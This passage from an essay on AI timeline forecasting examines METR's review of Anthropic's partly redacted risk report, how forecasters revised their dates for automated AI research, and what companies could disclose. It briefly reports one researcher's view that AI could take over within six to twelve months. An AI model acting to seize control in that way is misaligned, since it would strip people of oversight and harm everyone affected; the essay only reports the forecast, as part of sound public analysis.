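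Access to the redacted evidence made METR better informed than other outsiders, but it still had to estimate. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what to make of it.

The assessment also showed how much a public summary can leave out. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true speed-up was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

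The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but a forecaster could reasonably have read it and assumed a speed-up of 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned of that possibility almost four months after July 15, longer than Shlegeris's 2.5 months.

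### The forecasts that moved in November

The AI Futures Project published new forecasts on August 16, but Lifland and colleagues replaced them five days after METR's report. They estimated that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its normal rate, which is about the normal rate plus 80% of the 90% speed-up METR had measured. Under even the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%.

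All of them now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher, as defined earlier, would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They used several methods, with these results for the first milestone:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
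| Extend the speed-up that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's published figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date and depends most on METR's estimate. When Lifland and colleagues also required the model to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, its dates moved later. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

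Their revision was large for one report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR had an 80% chance of reporting such a high figure if AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times, and a 10% chance if it hadn't. Someone who had put the chance of that speedup at 4% should then have raised it to only 25%. Lifland and colleagues presumably never trusted their model that much, and they had other evidence, including the staff reports. They looked for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

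The revision also reversed one of the group's earlier grades. In February the group had graded AI's effect on AI research at only 0.17 times the pace of *AI 2027*. By its reading of METR's report, the same effect was now five months ahead of the scenario. Either the effect grew extremely fast during 2026 or one of the two estimates is badly off, and outsiders can't measure anything that would show which is true.

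Other well-informed people were also surprised. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz reports in his follow-up post that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. The post also includes a section on the many people who remained sceptical.

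### How much the public could have worked out

Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, and he thinks the others had made a mistake. People with inside information had been saying loudly that timelines were short, so in his view outsiders should have assumed that the information supported this. The argument has some merit, but company leaders benefit from saying that timelines are short, and Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 already looked much too early. METR's report gave outsiders a reason to believe one particular claim without having to believe the rest.

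Public data showed much of the acceleration, even to people without METR's access. Epoch AI's index rose about 1.5 times as fast between January and November as it had before, close to METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers. Todd, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's published figures on automation and projected nearly full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027.

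The private scores helped to rule out the reassuring interpretation that Mythos was a single jump and that progress before and after it had been normal. The public models alone left that interpretation open. Mowshowitz says it fails once the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models, which raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. dprkay still thinks a jump explains part of the acceleration. A line with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards fits the data quite well.

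The hidden evidence matters most for judging what is causing faster AI progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that if AI is speeding up research and its contribution keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If something else is responsible, there may be no such feedback. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, so even she had to rely on her colleagues' judgement about the cause.

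She calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. Capability depends on computing power and on better algorithms. If algorithms normally supply between half and two thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because METR's figure is uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments stays on its old path, then

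$$\text{algorithmic speed-up} = \sqrt{\text{labor speed-up}}$$

so researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this to about 10, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12, which she finds surprisingly close.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the result depends so heavily on the assumptions. If labor counted for 70% of algorithmic progress instead of half, the range before her final adjustment would be about 3 to 5. In May, METR (2026) had judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be very weak evidence, partly because it was small and people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, tried to infer the researchers' speed-up from a published figure on Anthropic's code output, and noted that colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. If researchers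 spend half their time on non-coding work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding can at most double their overall output.

METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major explanation, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) names computing power for experiments as another likely cause of the acceleration. That would also break the assumption behind Cotra's square root, since researchers with more chips can test more ideas without being faster themselves. METR saw data on computing power that could bear on this. Outsiders didn't, so although they know the pace roughly, they can't tell how much of the acceleration this cause explains. That makes it harder for them to forecast whether the pace will keep rising, because that depends on what is driving it.

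Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first but became less comfortable with them over the following weeks. His other argument would hold even without the redactions. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, which people with long timelines often accept may come soon. They expect AI to get stuck afterwards, for example because it has to collect data from other fields, and nothing METR found inside Anthropic shows whether that will happen.

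### Which forecasts suffer, and what companies could publish

Private knowledge clearly helps predict test scores a few months ahead, as the o3 announcement showed. That advantage shrinks quickly as forecasts look further ahead, as in the earlier example of a three-month lead. When forecasting the date of a milestone far beyond AI research, such as the automation of all jobs, an insider may know little more than a well-read outsider.

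Outsiders are at the greatest disadvantage in forecasting when AI will automate AI research. The progress happens inside AI companies, and the forecast depends on a feedback loop that outsiders can't measure. If forecasters don't know whether AI or extra experiments caused the recent acceleration, they can't narrow the date much by studying benchmarks more carefully.

Companies could make some useful disclosures with almost no effort. Redwood Research has asked Anthropic to publish the exact wording of its staff survey and how long people spent answering, and to say plainly if it doesn't take the results seriously. Redwood also wants the company and named leaders, such as co-founder Jared Kaplan, to state how large they think the speed-up is. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring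 and the staff survey, none of which readers could examine in full.

Governments could ask AI companies for more information. Under a California law, SB-53, companies already report to a state office every three months on the risks from models they use internally, but forecasters may not see those reports. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. Kokotajlo has argued for radical transparency, although Shlegeris thinks the political will for the most extreme versions doesn't exist.

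For timelines, the most valuable addition would be two series of numbers from each company: the scores of its best internal models, and the growth of its computing power for experiments, excluding what it uses for training and customers. Outsiders could use the second series to test Tadepalli's explanation. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is reasonable, but growth rates reveal much less than methods do, and companies could publish the numbers six months late and still give long-range forecasters most of what they need. By the random-walk formula, for a forecaster with 24 months of data, a six-month delay widens the error band by 32% when forecasting one year ahead, but by only 9% when forecasting five years ahead.
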